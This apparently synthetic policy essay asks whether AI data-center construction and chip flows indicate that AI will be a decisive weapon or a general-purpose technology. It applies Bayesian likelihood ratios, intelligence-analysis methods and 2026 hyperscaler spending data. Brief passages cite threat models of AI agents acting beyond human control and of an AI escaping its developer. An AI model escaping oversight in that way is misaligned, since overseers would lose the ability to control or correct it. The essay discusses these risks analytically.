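# Data-center construction and chip flows as signs of whether AI will be a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology

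## AI as a decisive weapon or as a general-purpose technology

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest projects draw a gigawatt of electricity or more, about what a large nuclear reactor generates. These sites need land, permits, substations, and chips that only a few firms can make, so governments and private researchers can track much of the construction from outside.

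A state that sees a rival building several data centers might conclude that the rival wants to be first to a form of AI that would settle the military balance between them. It might instead conclude that the rival's companies expect to sell a lot of software. The buildings could look the same in either case, and the state may have to respond before it knows which explanation is right.

In a superweapon regime, the first holder of sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive, lasting military or political advantage. In a general-purpose regime, AI spreads widely, becomes cheap and available from many suppliers, and shifts power gradually through adoption, as electricity did. An indicator is an observation meant to change how likely each regime seems. The indicators here come from the buildout (the construction of AI data centers with their chips, cooling and power supply) and from the movement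 of chips across borders.

### What the buildings contain

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. Using it requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions with those weights. An AI chip, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, does thousands of these operations in parallel, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Training a leading model on one chip would take far too long, so operators link many thousands of chips through a fast network and have to remove the heat they produce.

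The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference, and much the same hardware can do both. Training produces or improves a model by running examples or practice problems through the network, scoring the results, adjusting the weights, and repeating this for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own work. A developer's stock of chips therefore limits both how good a model it can train and how many copies of the trained model it can run at once.

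Hardware attracts strategic attention because AI development depends heavily on computing power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the most effective way to build AI has been to apply large amounts of computing power and data. He expects rivals to stay close behind American companies, partly by stealing their models, and thinks their main limit will be the computing power they have to adapt and run the models they obtain.

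### The superweapon regime

Williams (2026) summarizes the case for a superweapon regime in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The argument starts with the prediction that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. On this view, the loop will soon yield superintelligence, AI far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and the world will then change very quickly, rather than over decades as it did with electricity and the internet.

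Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, and that a country using them for weapons research could fit a century of military development into less than a decade. He illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improve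 themselves sufficiently fast.

He extends the argument to nuclear forces. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Because the advantage would be so large and cheating so easy, he calls a safety treaty between Washington and Beijing "fanciful".

Whether AI would be a decisive weapon depends heavily on how much military progress a year of AI research would produce. The 1991 Gulf War coalition had spent decades building its equipment and training people to use it, and automated scientists might well produce designs much faster than anyone could build tanks. Aschenbrenner acknowledges such frictions, but replies in part that AI would also automate factory labor, speeding up production along with design. He also suggests that the earliest superintelligences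 might be enough by themselves, because they could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking. Robot factories on the scale he imagines would be hard to miss, but an attack through computer networks might need little beyond an existing data center. Even observing the data center would give an incomplete picture of AI progress, since he attributes at least half of that progress to better algorithms, which no one can count from outside.

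### The general-purpose regime

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology when it finds uses in most industries, keeps improving for decades and prompts further inventions by its adopters. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of great-power competition on such technologies. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book by Wellisz (2024), explains that in this theory countries rise by adopting them broadly across the economy, and that dominance in a few leading industries matters much less.

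In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) described to the US Senate the difference between innovation capacity, the ability to make breakthroughs first, and diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through productive work. He argues that assessments centered on innovation overrated postwar Soviet science and technology because they gave too little weight to adoption. He saw a similar gap in China when he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an international ranking of countries, into the two groups. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion, against 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. The figures are old, but Ding was still making the argument in December 2025 on Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). By this argument, a country can build data centers and still fail to get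 its hospitals, factories and armed forces to use them well.

Ding's testimony concerned economic growth, and he allowed that a focus on innovation may be right for military power. He added only that an armed force can be first to field an advanced system but slow to adopt it across its branches. His work therefore supports the general-purpose regime as an account of economic competition but leaves open the possibility that AI will be a decisive weapon.

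Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI progresses through four stages, each with its own speed limit: invention of methods, product development, adoption by people and firms, and diffusion through society. Their main precedent is electricity. Dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organized, hired and trained workers. For AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People use AI far more now, so the argument rests more on the electricity precedent than on the survey.

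In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. A much more capable model would not be evidence against their view. So a state could prove that a rival's new data center had produced such a model and still not know whether AI will be a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology.

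If they are right, talk of an AI race is largely misplaced. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity. Edison grew rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Alexander makes the comparison on the condition that AI is "only" a normal transformative technology, which the superweapon camp denies.

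### Doubts about the first mover's advantage

AI could spread slowly through the economy and still be a decisive weapon if armed forces absorbed it much faster than firms do. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) doubts that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, would bring a decisive advantage. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. For example, Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on a gamble that could have failed if French and British generals had reacted faster, and although an AGI could have identified the best gamble, it could not have made it safe. In Ukraine, each drone innovation has led to jamming, netting and other countermeasures. Weisiger thinks cyberattack is the most plausible route to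 a large advantage, but he notes that an AGI would have no reliable way into systems with no network connection. He also expects a military AGI to have blind spots that enemies could exploit, but this argument is based on the AI of 2025 and weakens as models become more reliable.

He and Aschenbrenner flatly disagree about nuclear weapons, and James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives the fuller reply. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need a huge number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse. The defender could add decoys, randomize its movements, isolate its command systems or smuggle small weapons into the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state without it.

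His argument is strong for states with large, well-protected nuclear arsenals but weaker for the many states that have none. He reasons from what no intelligence could do, such as predict a private coin toss, whereas Aschenbrenner reasons from what billions of researchers might discover. There is little evidence yet for comparing the two arguments, and counting data centers would not settle the dispute.

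### Mixed and successive cases

The two regimes are a simplification, as testimony by Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND shows. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) distinguishes "wonder weapons" from "systemic shifts". A wonder weapon would emerge suddenly and favor whoever had it first, such as a cyber strike so effective that the victim cannot strike back in kind. A systemic shift would occur as many armed forces adopted AI at scale, changing the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, or centralized and decentralized command. Mitre says military history suggests that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than achieving a breakthrough first. He also lists three other problems: AI that coaches nonexperts in making dangerous weapons, AI agents that act independently, beyond human control, and the instability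 that a race for AGI could itself produce.

The wonder weapon belongs to the superweapon regime. The systemic shift fits the general-purpose regime, though its military consequences would be larger than the comparison with electricity might suggest. Help for nonexperts is harder to classify. A model that guides an amateur toward a pathogen does the most harm when it is cheap and widely available, so a general-purpose regime could be very dangerous without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Fearon thinks this is the more likely threat. An AI that escaped its developer's control does not fit the superweapon regime well either, because the first to build it would not really possess it. These cases can also occur together. AI could be spreading slowly through offices and factories while one laboratory had, for a year or so, an unmatched ability to break into computer networks.

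One regime could also follow the other. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends it more narrowly, as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The world might therefore spend years in a general-purpose regime and then leave it, and the data centers that companies had built to serve customers would still be available to run later systems.

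### What AI will do and what its builders believe

Discussions of the buildout often confuse what AI will turn out to be with what a particular government or company believes and intends. A data center is fairly direct evidence of its funder's expectations, because the funder decided to spend money on it. It is evidence about AI itself only to the extent that those expectations are well informed.

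*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", using the name he now prefers for advanced AI. A foreign government could reasonably infer from this that the United States means to race, but not whether winning would give it a decisive advantage.

Leaders' beliefs about AI can still start a war, whatever the technology can actually do. Karl Mueller of RAND, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that for deterrence and stability the rate of progress toward AGI matters less than what leaders think about it. Weisiger expects the military pursuit of AI to be destabilizing only if leaders accept exaggerated accounts of its immediate effects, and Mitre warns that misjudging a rival's capabilities or intentions could set off preemptive action. A state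 watching a rival's buildout can therefore misjudge the rival even if it understands the technology. Mueller suggests, for instance, that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use afterwards. A government with that plan would still have good reason to build data centers, since it would need them to run the models. In the United States, where private companies lead development, the builders' expectations may differ from the government's.

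Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. She observes that AI progress can't be counted like missiles, because the meaningful progress is in code, data and private computing clusters. Yet her remedy is for governments to follow each other's progress through outward signs, including compute footprints and the energy use of data centers. This works only if those signs reveal enough about what is happening inside the data centers.

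### The decisions that depend on the answer

Whether export controls on chips are the right policy depends largely on whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that keeping AI in few hands is appealing and possibly necessary if it becomes a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates the market and creates single points of failure. They would rather build resilience, partly through competition and openly available models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to contain. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, objects that nonproliferation depends on one chokepoint instead of spreading defenses across society, as resilience does.

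International agreements pose a similar difficulty, because they would be most valuable if AI were a superweapon, which is also when states would be most tempted to break them. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) points out that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that other states could see. She classes AGI with information technologies such as the internet, whose use is not visible to outsiders and on which states have reached only informal arrangements.

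The stakes are highest when states consider using force. Mueller lists data centers, chip foundries and power plants among the possible targets of a preventive attack, and some strategists propose a standing threat of sabotage as a deterrent. A state that holds back in a superweapon regime may lose its last chance to act, but a strike in a general-purpose regime would destroy civilian infrastructure and risk a war between great powers over a technology that both sides would soon have anyway. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be decisive, governments will have to decide whether to act before they know what the technology can do. They would have to rely on indicators, which help only if they appear early enough and are much more likely in one regime than in the other.

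## How to measure what an indicator is worth

An indicator must pass three tests to be useful as a warning. It must be early, so that a government has enough time to respond between when observers can first see the indicator and when the event it warns of occurs (the lead time). It must be verifiable, so that observers can confirm it and show others the evidence. It must also be diagnostic, meaning that it is much more likely in one regime than in the other. A gigawatt data center is likely to be both early and verifiable, since it takes a long time to build and is easy to see. But confirming that someone is building one is evidence for the superweapon regime only if such data centers would be much rarer in a general-purpose regime.

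### Signals and noise

Governments met the same difficulty half a century ago with civilian nuclear power. The strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter and their colleague Gregory Jones examined it in a 1979 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009). They wanted inspectors to get signals of a weapons program that were early enough to act on and clear enough to stand out from the "noise" of ordinary civilian activity. Some responses also required the signals to be public, because a government may be unable to use evidence that would expose its source.

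India was one of the main cases the Wohlstetters and Jones studied. In the mid-1950s it decided to build a plant to separate plutonium, which it planned to stockpile as fuel for a type of reactor that was still decades away. The plan made little economic sense, but it resembled the plans of industrial countries, and Canada and the United States cooperated with India's nuclear program. India later used plutonium from its CIRUS research reactor in the nuclear explosive it tested in 1974. The Wohlstetters and Jones thought the early decisions were probably sincere, so an inspector in the 1950s could have confirmed every fact about the plant, and even known its planners' intentions, without learning that it would help to produce a bomb.

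The essay therefore counts warning time from the moment when observers can reliably tell a military program from a civilian one. For a country that already holds separated plutonium, that moment might come only days or hours before it has a weapon. American scientists assembled the first nuclear device, for the 1945 Trinity test, in 26 hours, including time for sleep. Similarly, observers who spot a data center two years before it opens have two years' notice of more computing power, but much less notice of a superweapon regime if nobody can tell the regimes apart until the chips are running.

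Roberta Wohlstetter popularized the distinction between signals and noise in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. As the History News Network summarizes her usage, signals were the intelligence that pointed to what happened, and noise was the many conflicting reports that pointed elsewhere. She concluded that American analysts had enough relevant material, but too much irrelevant material surrounded it. Messages that later looked like unmistakable warnings were ambiguous when they arrived.

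Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the signals and the noise were mostly in different reports, so a better analyst might have separated them. A dual-use reactor or data center can be signal and noise at once. More photographs would help verify what the facility is, but they would not necessarily make it better evidence for one explanation over another.

### Comparing hypotheses

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) gives intelligence analysts' standard illustration of diagnosticity. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause fever.

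Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* turns the idea into a procedure. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. Most people instead choose a favorite explanation and look for support. They usually find plenty, but don't notice that most of it would fit the other explanations too. Intelligence agencies have adopted the procedure to counter this confirmation bias (Dhami et al., 2019).

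Heuer uses invented evidence to work through whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. Heuer advises analysts to remove from their table of evidence any item that fits every hypothesis equally well.

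Applied to AI, the procedure would produce a table with the two regimes as columns and the data-center buildout as one of the rows. Most people would mark the buildout as consistent with both regimes. That is a good start, but "consistent" could mean that the buildout is 95% likely under a regime or only 30% likely, and the difference matters a great deal.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% belief in the superweapon regime is 0.20 divided by 0.80, or odds of 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

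*odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation in the superweapon regime divided by its probability in the general-purpose regime. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, so the observation is worthless as an indicator.

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst initially gives the superweapon regime a 20% probability. She thinks a very large buildout is 95% likely in that regime and 85% likely in the general-purpose regime, where companies would also have commercial reasons to build. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. When she sees the buildout, her odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.28, a probability of about 22%.

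Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 200 are in the superweapon regime, and 190 of those have a buildout. The other 800 are in the general-purpose regime, and 680 of those have one too. The analyst sees a buildout, so she is in one of these 870 worlds, and the probability that hers is in the superweapon regime is 190 out of 870, or about 22%.

Even if the buildout were certain in the superweapon regime, the ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.85, or 1.18, and her belief would still be about 23%. The ratio can't go higher because the buildout has an 85% probability in the general-purpose regime. To get from 20% to an even chance, she would need a ratio of 4, which is possible only for an observation with a probability of 25% or less in that regime.

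Anyone who thinks the buildout is strong evidence should therefore dispute the 85%. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only that number.

| Probability of the buildout in a general-purpose regime (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the superweapon regime after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.12 | 22% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 28% |
| 30% | 3.17 | 44% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 70% |

An observation's place in the table depends on how the analyst describes it. "Companies are building many data centers" might belong in the top row, while a more specific pattern of building could belong lower down. She should settle on the description and its probabilities before she looks, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever happened is what one regime would have produced. Heuer similarly recommends naming in advance the developments that would change one's mind.

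These probabilities are judgments, and there is no good way to check them. A doctor can learn from thousands of earlier patients how often a symptom accompanies a disease, and the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) proposes borrowing methods from medicine to score intelligence forecasts. But there are no past cases from which to learn how often an indicator appears when advanced AI does or does not turn out to be a decisive weapon. The rule has been hard to apply even to more ordinary questions. CIA analysts tried it on three problems, and *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports that the results were least satisfying for the most complex one, the Middle East.

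The arithmetic is still useful because it makes people state where they disagree and sets reasonable expectations for what evidence can do. Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction*, another CIA article, that evidence seldom settles a case in favor of one hypothesis. It usually just makes some hypotheses a little more or less likely.

### Five signs of one boom

An analyst might hope to make up for weak indicators by collecting many of them. Suppose she learns that companies are borrowing heavily, buying land, contracting for power, ordering chips and putting up buildings. She gives each of these the same probabilities as before, 95% and 85%, and multiplies her odds by about 1.12 five times. The combined ratio of about 1.74 raises her belief from 20% to about 30%.

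This is right only if the five signs are independent within each regime, so that seeing one makes the others no more likely. They almost certainly aren't, because a company that decides to build a data center needs money, land, power and chips, whatever it thinks AI will become. If a single investment boom drives all five signs, then after the analyst sees one, the other four are nearly certain in both regimes. Those four each have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the right answer stays near 22%.

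The general rule is to judge each new indicator by its probability given the regime and everything already observed. When the signs overlap only partly, the resulting probability will usually fall between 22% and 30%. Weak evidence can add up if it is independent. Thirty independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise a 20% belief to about 88%. But it would be hard to find thirty facts about data centers that did not depend on the same few investment decisions.

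Signs that share a cause are still useful for verification. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) gives an example in its reconstruction of the days before Pearl Harbor, when the US Navy had two radio stations listening for the Japanese carriers. The paper estimates that one station had a 70% chance of working and the other 90%. There was only a 3% chance that neither worked, so the Navy could be fairly sure that a silence was real, although the second station could not show where a silent fleet was going.

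Power contracts and construction permits can corroborate a satellite image in the same way. They reduce doubt that the boom is real, but the 22% is already based on the assumption that it is. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on one another as a single source, and an analyst could likewise treat all the signs of one boom as a single indicator.

### What a missing buildout would mean

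The same illustrative numbers give a very different result if there is no buildout. The probability of no buildout is 5% in the superweapon regime and 15% in the general-purpose regime, a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The analyst's odds on the superweapon regime fall from 0.25 to about 0.083, which lowers her belief in it from 20% to about 8%. Hardware may therefore be more useful for ruling out the superweapon regime than for confirming it.

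Before looking, the analyst sees an 87% chance of finding a buildout, which would raise her belief by about 2 percentage points, and a 13% chance of not finding one, which would lower it by about 12. A missing buildout is strong evidence because it would be a surprise. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, as they should, because if she expected her belief to rise or fall on average, she should have changed it already.

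Heuer reaches a similar conclusion without arithmetic. Consistent evidence can't prove a hypothesis, however much of it there is, because it may also fit rival hypotheses, but one clearly inconsistent fact may be enough to reject it. He therefore tells analysts to try to disprove their hypotheses and to notice what is missing. When a country seems to be preparing an attack, for instance, the steps it has not taken may be the more important evidence.

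Not seeing something is informative only if observers would have seen it had it been there. In 1998 India surprised the United States by testing nuclear weapons, after American intelligence had reported no indication that a test was coming soon. Heuer argues that a government planning a test would have hidden its preparations, so analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see any evidence.

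Even a small chance of concealment can make the absence of a visible buildout almost useless as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the builder in the superweapon regime hides the whole buildout, while companies in the general-purpose regime hide nothing. The chance of seeing no buildout in the superweapon regime rises from 5% to 14.5%, almost the same as the 15% in the general-purpose regime. Seeing no buildout would lower the analyst's belief in the superweapon regime only from 20% to about 19.5%.

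Pearl Harbor was a harder case because the silence was itself a clue. The last radio signals the Navy attributed to the Japanese carriers came on November 26, 1941, and placed the ships in home waters. Analysts then heard nothing until the attack on December 7, and some reported no sign of the fleet moving. Blum and Paté-Cornell instead ask how likely silence would be at each possible location. They use 80% for home waters or the open ocean, 50% near a likely target, and 20% around the Pacific islands where American analysts expected heavy radio traffic. With these figures, each silent day makes an attack on the Philippines slightly less likely and one on Hawaii slightly more likely.

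Companies are building AI data centers on an enormous scale, so for the world as a whole we already have the weaker of the two signals. The stronger signal, a lack of chips and construction, may still be available for individual countries. A country that has few AI chips and no large data centers, and could not easily hide them, is unlikely to be the first to reach a decisive form of AI. This helps a government decide which rivals to watch, but it does not show whether a decisive form of AI is possible.

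### When a change in belief should change a decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to take a step that would be right in a superweapon regime and wrong in a general-purpose one. If it acts and the regime is general-purpose, it has responded to a false alarm, with loss F. If it waits and the regime is a superweapon regime, it has missed the threat, with loss M. Each loss is relative to having made the right choice.

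Let p be the government's belief in the superweapon regime. The expected cost of waiting is p × M, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when the cost of waiting is greater, which works out as:

*p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the government should act when p is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should act when p is above 10%.

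A weak indicator shifts the probability only slightly, so it changes the decision only if the threshold for acting lies within that small shift. In the example, seeing a buildout raises p from 20% to about 22%, which changes the decision only if a miss is between about 3.6 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. A government that thinks a miss is twice as bad should wait whether or not it sees a buildout, and one that thinks it is ten times as bad should have acted already. The absence of a buildout would matter over a much wider range, because it would lower p to about 8% and reverse the decision of any government that thinks a miss is between 4 and 12 times as bad.

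When the probability threshold for acting is extremely low, the decision can depend almost entirely on the losses assumed. Blum and Paté-Cornell's reconstruction assigns a loss of 1 to an unwarned attack on Hawaii and 0.00001 to an alert, so an alert is worthwhile at a probability of around one in 100,000. In their model, an alert is worthwhile on December 2, five days before the attack, when the estimated danger was still too small to show on their chart. Even on December 6, the modeled probability of an attack on Hawaii within the next week was only 2.5%. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how the commanders weighed these losses, so they chose the figures from their own sense of history, and they acknowledge that the result depends heavily on that choice.

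The model also assumes that the attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. The best policy is then to wait for more information until only the time needed to respond remains, which the model assumes is two days for Hawaii. The assumption that the attack will come does not carry over to AI. A superweapon regime may never come, so a government that waits for clearer signs may be avoiding a mistake.

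Different responses also have different thresholds. Protecting military computer networks against AI-assisted attack is useful even if AI is not a decisive weapon, so a false alarm does little harm and the threshold is low. A 20% belief that AI will be a decisive weapon would probably justify it without any evidence from data centers. The threshold for sabotaging or bombing a rival's data centers is much higher, because a false alarm could mean a war between nuclear powers. But someone who expects a superweapon to bring permanent defeat will also see great harm in a miss, and may arrive at a low threshold even for an attack. Disagreements about these harms can move the threshold by tens of percentage points, while seeing the buildout moves the belief by only two in this example.

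## Why heavy investment is expected in both cases

An analyst who thinks an enormous buildout is 85% likely even if AI is a general-purpose technology learns little from seeing one. Someone disputing the 85% would have to show that companies hoping only to sell a useful technology would have built much less than companies actually have. That may be impossible to show, because firms might buy every chip they can get whether they want customers or a decisive advantage.

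### Spending in late 2026

The largest spenders are four hyperscalers, the companies that build computing facilities on the biggest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that their combined capital spending was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars together in 2027. These totals include some spending outside AI, such as Amazon's on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

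Much of the money goes into cloud computing, the rental of computing power and software over the internet, which is growing very fast. Amazon (2026) reported that revenue at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rose 39% in a year, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's Azure cloud service grew 48%, according to the company's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

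Customers have also signed contracts for services that the companies have yet to deliver. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, according to 鲍's report on Amazon's call with investors, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. AWS, Microsoft and Alphabet together have a backlog of about $1.8 trillion.

Even so, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, three of the four companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. This means they spent more cash on operations and capital investment than they took in.

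| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Cloud revenue (growth over a year) | Contracted backlog | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $46.0 billion (39%) | $578 billion (AWS) | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $30.7 billion (103%) | $568 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $33.2 billion (48%) | $677 billion | +$18.6 billion |
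| Meta | $34.9 billion | no comparable business | none comparable | −$2.1 billion |

A $5.2 billion European fine and the stockpiling of its own AI chips to sell to others made Alphabet's result worse than construction alone would have. But 王 cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that six of the largest builders will together have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and recover only by 2029.

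The companies have also committed to spending far into the future. Alphabet's quarterly filing, detailed in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for chips, servers and electricity. It also lists $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have yet to start, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. In June, Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling new shares to help pay for the buildout.

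### A firm that builds until it stops paying

A simple model shows how much of this a purely commercial firm might do. The numbers are invented. A company is deciding how many gigawatts of data centers to build, and each gigawatt costs $50 billion over its life, including chips and electricity. The first gigawatt would earn $100 billion. Each further one would earn $2 billion less than the one before, because the company serves its best-paying customers first. Once it has built Q gigawatts, the next one earns 100 − 2Q billion dollars, and the company should keep building until that equals the cost:

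*100 − 2Q = 50, so Q = 25 gigawatts*

Now suppose the company also sees a 5% chance that AI offers a decisive prize, worth $10 trillion to whoever wins it. If the prize exists, each extra gigawatt raises the company's chance of winning it by 2 percentage points. The prize then adds 0.05 × 0.02 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, to the expected return on every gigawatt:

*100 − 2Q + 10 = 50, so Q = 30 gigawatts*

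The company builds a fifth more. If it thought the prize had a 20% chance of existing, each gigawatt would be worth an extra $40 billion and the company would build 45 gigawatts. So the view that the buildout is informative is partly right, because the amount a company builds can depend heavily on what it believes about the prize when nothing limits construction.

An outsider can see that the company is building 30 gigawatts, but not why. A company that expected no decisive prize would also build 30 if it expected the first gigawatt to earn $110 billion instead of $100 billion. Forecasts of AI revenue differ by much more than 10%, so an observer who doesn't know the company's forecast can't infer its beliefs about the prize from how much it builds.

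The $10 trillion may also be too high. A government would probably take control of a decisive weapon, perhaps paying the company much less than it was worth. The company could therefore expect to keep only a small part of an immense prize, and how much it builds depends on what it expects to keep.

### When supply sets the limit

In the model, the company can build as much as it likes, but real companies need chips and power that suppliers may not be able to deliver. If supply is limited, the company builds the smaller of the amount it wants and the amount it can get.

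| Most the company can obtain | Built for commercial revenue alone | Built with a 5% chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts |
| 28 gigawatts | 25 gigawatts | 28 gigawatts |
| 20 gigawatts | 20 gigawatts | 20 gigawatts |
| 15 gigawatts | 15 gigawatts | 15 gigawatts |

Once the limit falls below 25 gigawatts, the two companies build the same amount. That amount would also be the same whether the chance of a prize was 20% or 90%. Observers therefore could not infer what a company believed from even an accurate count of its buildings and chips.

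Supply seems to be the limit at present. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October that customers' demand still exceeds what the company can supply. Microsoft also cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that his company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast. Executives have an interest in making demand sound strong, but Microsoft's spending cut is harder to explain without a supply shortage.

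Scarcity should still raise prices. At 15 gigawatts, one more gigawatt is worth $70 billion to the commercial company and $80 billion to the company that hopes for a prize, so the company hoping for a prize would pay more to be supplied first. An observer might hope to tell whether a company expects a prize from how much it will pay for faster supply.

However, ordinary revenue can explain why a company would pay a very high price to open a data center sooner. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center over 12 years in each of ten countries. Their model counts revenue from selling computing time but no payoff from a decisive weapon. In the United States, such a site would bring in nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. A year's delay would cost it about $550 million in lifetime value,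 more than the $441 million it would lose if the price of its electricity doubled. A company that pays twice the usual rate for power in order to open a year early may therefore be doing so for the ordinary revenue alone.

The supply argument has two weaknesses. One is that the limit can move. When buyers offer more, suppliers build more factories and power plants, and Alphabet's long-term purchase commitments give them a reason to. Over five or ten years, belief in a prize could increase the number of chips in the world as well as their price. The argument holds best over a year or two, roughly the time it takes to finish a large data center. (Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States.)

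The other weakness is that the demand may not be purely commercial. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing from suppliers including Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceXAI, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Of this, $44.9 billion will go to Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Two other sources give higher totals, with $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

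After reading Anthropic's entire IPO prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement. If so, some of the revenue that cloud companies count as ordinary demand comes from a customer that is planning for AI to improve itself. Without such customers, demand might fall below the limit on supply, and the two versions of the model would again predict different levels of investment.

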